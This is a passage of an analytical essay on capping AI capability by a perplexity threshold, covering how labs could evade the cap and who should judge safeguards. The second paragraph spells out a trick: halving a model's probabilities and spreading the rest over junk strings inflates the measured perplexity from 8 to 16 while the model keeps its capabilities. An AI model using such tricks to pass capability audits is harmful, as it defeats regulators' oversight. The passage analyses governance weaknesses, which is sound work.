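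However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than for predicting text. This can make a model much better at a job without lowering its perplexity. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep building more capable systems, much as the naval powers built cruisers when a treaty limited their battleships.

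A laboratory could game the measure even more simply. It could take a model with a perplexity of 8 and add a step that halves every probability the model assigns, then spreads the other half thinly over meaningless strings of characters. The measured perplexity would double to 16, but the model would still rank real words in the same order and could do the same work once the laboratory removed the step. Auditors could look for such tricks only if they had access to the model itself.

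The laboratories could agree on several measures and let an independent body replace any that stopped tracking capability. That body would have some of the power of an agenda-setter, because its choice of measures would affect when laboratories with different training methods reached the limit. For example, a laboratory that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would gain if the body kept perplexity as a measure.

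Judging the safeguards would create a similar conflict. The company closest to the limit would have the strongest reason to call its safeguards adequate, and its rivals would gain from a longer delay, so neither could be trusted to decide alone. If the companies decided together, they might all approve weak safeguards so that they could resume, which would endanger people who had no vote.
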